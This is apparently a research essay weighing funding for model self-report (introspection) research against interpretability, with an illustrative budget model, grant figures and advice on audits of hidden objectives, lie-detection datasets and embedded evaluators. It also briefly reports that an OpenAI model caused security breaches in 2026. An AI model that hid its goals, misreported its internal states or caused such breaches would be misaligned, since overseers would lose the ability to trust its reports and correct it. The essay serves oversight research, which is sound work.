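Public headcounts are rough. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates 100 to 200 full-time equivalents in reverse-engineering, 50 to 100 in sparse coding (which includes sparse autoencoders), 50 to 100 in monitoring concepts with tools such as probes, and 30 to 60 in pragmatic interpretability, the approach Google DeepMind's team turned to. These figures can't be summed, because one person can appear in several categories. For example, the review names the same ten people under pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability".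 It is also based on only about two hours of work per entry.

The review has no category for introspection research. The nearest one, tests of situational awareness and self-awareness, has 30 to 70 full-time equivalents, but much of that work tests whether models can tell they are being tested. Other studies of self-reports are scattered through the review. Lindsey's injection study is listed among Anthropic's outputs, and two papers on training models to confess or to report hidden objectives are listed under post-training. The review therefore gives no headcount for introspection research, and any ratio between the two fields would be a guess.

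Arb Research doesn't collate funding figures either, so the best evidence is what individual funders have announced. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, ran a call in 2026 for interpretability research on detecting deception by models and steering them towards honesty. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* lists awards of $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, with a deadline of 26 May 2026. IIUM's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a notice to staff at a Malaysian university, describes the programme as a pilot, with more to follow if it makes progress. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes a broader Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI, which offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, with a deadline of 17 May 2026.

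Other funders' programmes are broader still. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety, according to an undated listing by Granted AI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the Alignment Project had £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. UK AISI's website, *The Alignment Project*, says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. None of these figures shows how much money goes to introspection research.

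Private investors have put large sums into interpretability. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on a possible purchase of Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. A valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, not how much the company spends on research. There is no comparable figure for private investment in introspection research.

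### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration. Nobody has measured how quickly either kind of research pays off, so its costs are invented. A funder has 100 units of money and spends s on making self-reports better and r on interpretability. Let a be the chance that questioning a model reveals a given hidden problem, and b the chance that interpretability tools find it:

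a = 1 − e^(−s/40)

b = 1 − e^(−r/80)

Both chances start at zero and level off as spending grows. Interpretability costs twice as much for the same result, since raising b to 63% takes 80 units, while raising a to 63% takes 40.

The overall chance of catching the problem, V, depends on how much a report is worth. In outcome A, auditors can trust reports without checking them, so a problem escapes only if both methods miss it:

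V = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

In outcome B, a report counts only when interpretability confirms it:

V = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − ab)

Here interpretability may find the problem without a report, with probability b. If it doesn't, a report may still point to the problem, with probability a, and a follow-up investigation may confirm it, again with probability b. In outcome C, reports carry no information, so V = b.

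To find the cross-effect in B, multiply out the formula to get V = b + ab − ab². An increase in a then adds b − b² per unit, and the rate at which that changes with b is 1 − 2b. The same steps give −1 in A and 0 in C. Since more spending always raises a and b, the cross-effect of spending has the same sign. In B, for example, it is

∂²V/∂s∂r = a′(s) · b′(r) · (1 − 2b)

where a′(s) and b′(r) are the gains from one more unit of spending, both positive.

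The two investments are therefore always substitutes in A. In B they are complements until interpretability alone catches half of all problems, which takes about 55 units (80 ln 2), and substitutes after that. Improving weak tools lets people confirm many reports that they otherwise couldn't, but strong tools would find most of those problems without a report.

### The best splits

In A, the funder should spend everything on self-reports, a split of 100/0, which catches a problem with probability 0.918. In C, the best split is 0/100, with a probability of 0.713. For B, we need to know what happens when the funder moves a little money from interpretability to self-reports:

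dV/ds = (1 − b)(2b − 1 − a)/80

This is positive only when 2b − 1 is greater than a. The first 55 units should therefore all go to interpretability, and a third of everything after that to self-reports. With 100 units, the best split is about 15 for self-reports and 85 for interpretability, which gives a probability of 0.725.

In B, the funder should spend nothing on self-reports until they change from complements to interpretability into substitutes for it.

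The two thresholds are equal here only because interpretability costs exactly twice as much, and at another cost ratio they would differ. Whatever the ratio, the sign of the cross-effect isn't enough to decide where to spend the next pound, because it shows only how one investment changes the value of the other.

A funder who can't tell which outcome holds has to choose one split for all three. If the outcomes are equally likely, the best split gives about 8 units to self-reports and 92 to interpretability, with an average probability of 0.716. This is barely better than spending everything on interpretability (0.713), and any split that gives self-reports up to 16 units comes within about 0.002 of the best. If A has a 60% chance and B and C have 20% each, the best split gives about 31 units to self-reports and 69 to interpretability, with an average probability of 0.741.

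There is a simple test for whether self-reports should get any money at all. Starting from 0/100, moving the first unit to self-reports brings a gain in A, 0.43 times that gain in B, and an equally large loss in C. Writing P for the probability of each outcome, the move pays if

P(A) + 0.43 · P(B) > P(C)

A funder who thinks reports are more likely than not to be empty should therefore spend everything on interpretability.

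Funders who don't want to put odds on the outcomes could instead limit their worst-case shortfall. A 28/72 split never falls more than 0.12 short of the best split for whichever outcome holds. Spending everything on interpretability can fall 0.20 short, while spending everything on self-reports catches nothing in B or C.

### If interpretability were cheaper or dearer

The results depend heavily on relative cost. The table gives the best split (self-reports first) and the probability of catching a problem when interpretability costs as much as self-reports, twice as much or four times as much. For the first and last cases, 40 and 160 replace the 80 in the formula for b.

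| | Same cost | Twice the cost | Four times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Any split (0.918) | 100/0 (0.918) | 100/0 (0.918) |
| Outcome B | 0/100 (0.918) | 15/85 (0.725) | 17/83 (0.488) |
| Outcome C | 0/100 (0.918) | 0/100 (0.713) | 0/100 (0.465) |
| Unknown, equal odds | 0/100 (0.918) | 8/92 (0.716) | 29/71 (0.508) |
| Unknown, 60% on A | 0/100 (0.918) | 31/69 (0.741) | 57/43 (0.611) |

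If self-reports and interpretability cost the same, the funder can't do better than spending the whole budget on interpretability, because a problem it finds counts in every outcome, while a self-report doesn't always count. The case for funding self-reports therefore depends on their being cheaper.

Self-reports are often cheaper than interpretability methods, since reruns can supply the training answers for a few dollars, whereas natural language autoencoders take a lot of computing to train. But concept vectors and probes are cheap too. A funder should therefore compare self-reports with probes and with reverse-engineering separately, because probes may cost about the same as self-reports, while reverse-engineering may cost far more than four times as much.

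### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose a funder considers the three outcomes equally likely and can learn which one holds before spending anything. It would choose the best split for that outcome, and its average probability of catching a problem would be (0.918 + 0.725 + 0.713)/3 = 0.786. The best split chosen without knowing the outcome gives 0.716, so knowing raises the probability by 0.07. In this model, that gain is large enough that the funder could spend 19 of its 100 units on finding out and still do as well as it would have without knowing.

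Most of this value comes from learning whether A holds. An experiment that settled only that would be worth 0.066, because a funder that learned it could trust reports would move all its money to them. An experiment that settled only whether reports are empty would be worth 0.027.

Weak evidence is worth much less. An experiment that gave the right answer about whether A holds 80% of the time would be worth 0.014, or just under four units of the budget. After a positive result, the funder would give A only a two-thirds chance and would split its money about 38/62. After a negative result, it would spend everything on interpretability.

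If both methods cost the same per problem found, the knowledge is worth nothing, because a 0/100 split is best whatever the funder learns. If one costs four times as much as the other, the knowledge is worth 0.115. A funder should therefore roughly estimate what each method costs per problem found before paying for an expensive experiment on self-reports.

### Objections to the model

The formula for B assumes that interpretability's chance of finding a problem is independent of its chance of confirming a report of it. In practice, a tool that can't find a problem may be unable to confirm it for the same reason. If that were always so, reports would add nothing and B would be the same as C.

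The opposite error is also possible, because a report tells investigators where to look. Suppose that a cheap check, such as rerunning the model without the doctor's remark, confirms 90% of true reports and costs the funder nothing. Then

V = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − 0.9a)

The cross-effect becomes −0.9, so the two are substitutes throughout. The best split moves from 15/85 to 88/12, with a probability of 0.828. The advice for B therefore depends on who or what does the checking. It applies much better to reports of present states, which behaviour may never reveal, than to reports of tendencies that an auditor can test with reruns.

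Which outcome holds can depend on the kind of report, since a model's reports of one kind may be trustworthy while those of another are uninformative. Research can also change the outcome. Many models that revealed nothing without Shenoy and colleagues' adapter gave correct descriptions with it. Some money spent on self-reports is therefore an attempt to bring about outcome A, which the budget model doesn't account for. A new round of training may also change what a model reports, so reports that were trustworthy may stop being so.

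V measures only the share of problems that someone catches. It ignores false alarms and weights a harmless quirk the same as a dangerous goal. It also leaves out the other benefits people expect from each field. Arb Research says the hope behind reverse-engineering is to predict how models will act in new situations and to change their goals safely. Li hopes that self-explanation will let ordinary users understand the systems they rely on. A funder who cares most about either benefit should divide the budget differently.

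This analysis can't justify choosing an 8/92 split over a 15/85 split. But a funder who pays only for reports will do badly in any model where unconfirmed reports might be worthless, and the advantage of self-reports still depends on their cost. Two investments can also be complements even when one of them should get all the money.

### What to do under each outcome

If auditors can trust self-reports, new money should go to them, but the funder should keep funding some interpretability. Moving 10 units back to interpretability lowers the probability from 0.918 to 0.907, but it gives the funder a team that can check a sample of reports whenever a new model appears. That seems worthwhile, because Macar and colleagues found that training strongly affects whether a model reports what it detects.

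If a model's reports count only once confirmed, interpretability should be funded first. It is probably still some way short of catching half of all problems. On AuditBench, an agent with the best interpretability tool succeeded 44% of the time, and that agent could also question the model. Schmidt Sciences noted in its 2026 call that no universal detector of deceptive behaviour exists yet. More of the money should go to tools that test a specific claim, such as steering and activation patching, than to attempts to map whole models. Introspection researchers can help by training models to name a condition or a component in their reports, because investigators can test those claims.

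If reports are empty, the case for funding introspection research is the chance that it could change that. Spending 10 units on it loses 0.038 in this outcome, more than three times the loss from spending 10 units on interpretability in A. A much smaller sum would pay for repeating the standard tests on each new model. Trained explainers are still worth funding because they read activations and don't depend on the target's honesty, but they need checking as much as reports do.

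### Money that serves both

Some spending helps both fields. Researchers can test both questioning and probing on a set of models with confirmed faults, or on a collection of lies that models have told. Schmidt Sciences, the research infrastructure project NDIF and Cadenza Labs ran a competition to build such collections of lies, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition* lists a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 of computing for each chosen team, plus $15,000 if its dataset meets the specification.

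Suppose that 20 of the 100 units go to shared tools and count in full towards both s and r, and the other 80 go to interpretability. If the outcomes are equally likely, the probability of catching a problem rises from 0.716 to 0.778, which is nearly as good as knowing the outcome in advance. If each shared unit were only three-quarters as useful to each field as a dedicated one, the probability would still rise to 0.749. Few tools will serve both fields that well, but this suggests that a funder should look for them before debating the split.

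Staff can also serve both fields. Lindsey's experiments, and those of Macar, Zou and their colleagues, needed people who could both design questions for a model and change its activations. People with both skills can move between the fields as the evidence changes, so hiring them makes a wrong budget split less harmful.

### Advice for a laboratory

A laboratory has its models' weights, activations and training data, so it can do research that outsiders can't. It can test its newest models' self-reports, compare those reports with activations from real use, and search the training data for the cause of a fault, as Anthropic did when one of its models replied in Russian.

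It also has the most to lose by closing an interpretability team. Suppose it did so and then found that self-reports were uninformative. If rebuilding the team took half of the next 100 units, interpretability would catch 46% of problems instead of 71%. Self-report research is easier to restart because much of it needs only prompts, fine-tuning and reruns. While the outcome is uncertain, a laboratory should be slower to cut interpretability than introspection research.

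The need can arise suddenly. The Information reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. A laboratory can hire outside help, but outsiders need time to learn its systems.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would bring in researchers from Goodfire, Transluce, and the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the aim as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. This may be a good way to find faults, but people outside OpenAI will learn less from it than from a published assessment.

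### Advice for a philanthropic funder

A philanthropy usually adds a small amount to a large existing total, so it should start from what others have spent. Suppose the best overall split is 8% for introspection research and 92% for interpretability, and others have already put 90 of 100 units into interpretability. A philanthropy with the last 10 units should then spend eight of them on introspection research, whereas copying the overall split would put less than one there. This is hard to apply because there is no headcount for introspection research, and funding a proper count would be a cheap first grant.

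Private money also affects the choice. Investors will pay for interpretability tools that customers want to buy. They have less reason to pay for public test sets, replications, or studies that might show a popular tool doesn't work. A philanthropy can also look for neglected projects instead of waiting for proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement in which participants, mentored by a Coefficient Giving programme officer, can pitch neglected work to potential grantees and help start new organisations.

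Researchers who lack access to a frontier model's activations can use an interpretability grant to study only open models, or older ones if a laboratory cooperates. A philanthropy could pay the salaries of researchers who work inside a laboratory, so that they don't depend on the laboratory for their income. The terms of such an arrangement matter as much as the money. According to Mowshowitz, six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

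Grants also take time to produce results. A three-year project funded in summer 2026 would end more than a year after March 2028, which Arb Research lists among the dates by which leading laboratories expect to automate AI research fully. Long grants still make sense for keeping a team together, but the funder should ask for usable results along the way. A pilot like Schmidt Sciences' is one way to do this, since the funder can start with a small programme and expand it if it works.

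### Advice for a government

Governments, unlike other funders, can require access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman promised this level of access in September, but Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November arrangement falls short of it.

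How much access outside researchers have to a model affects what the rest of the budget can achieve. If they can only question the model, better interpretability tools don't help them. If they can read its activations but not its training data, they may find a fault but be unable to trace its cause. A government that plans to fund interpretability should therefore settle the terms of access first, or restrict its grants to open models.

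Evaluators also need secure infrastructure, because laboratories won't risk leaking their weights or training data. Such infrastructure is one of the topics in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It is a good fit for public funding because many evaluators could share it, but no single evaluator has a reason to build it for the others. It would serve introspection research and interpretability equally.

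A government can afford to fund expertise for a few years even if it seems unnecessary. If laboratories decide they can trust self-reports and cut their interpretability teams, a public institute could keep a small team to check that decision and to train others if it proves wrong.

### Which experiments to pay for first

The first experiment should ask a model to identify the cases where a doctor's remark changed its diagnosis, because most of the value lies in learning whether auditors can trust a model's reports without help from interpretability. Researchers can check the model's answers by rerunning each case without the remark, so they don't need access to activations. Almost any funder could pay for the experiment, and it would be cheap enough to repeat on every major model.

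The funder should decide beforehand what result would change its budget. One possible threshold is 90% accuracy, the point in the earlier example where better reports began to make checking less valuable. To show with 95% confidence that a model exceeds this threshold, researchers would need at least 96 correct reports out of 100 independent ones. They should also count the swayed answers that the model failed to report, since a model that rarely reports being swayed could pass this test and still be of little use.

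The next experiment should be the blind audit by two teams, which would cost much more. It should start with open models, which the teams can audit without a laboratory's permission. The audit would show which faults both teams miss and give estimates of a and b to replace the invented ones. The teams should record their hours and computing costs for each fault they find, because the cost ratio affects the best split as much as the odds do.

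The experiment that varies text and injected concepts independently can follow. A model could do well on injected concepts and still fail to notice that a doctor had swayed it, so a good result wouldn't by itself justify moving money away from interpretability.
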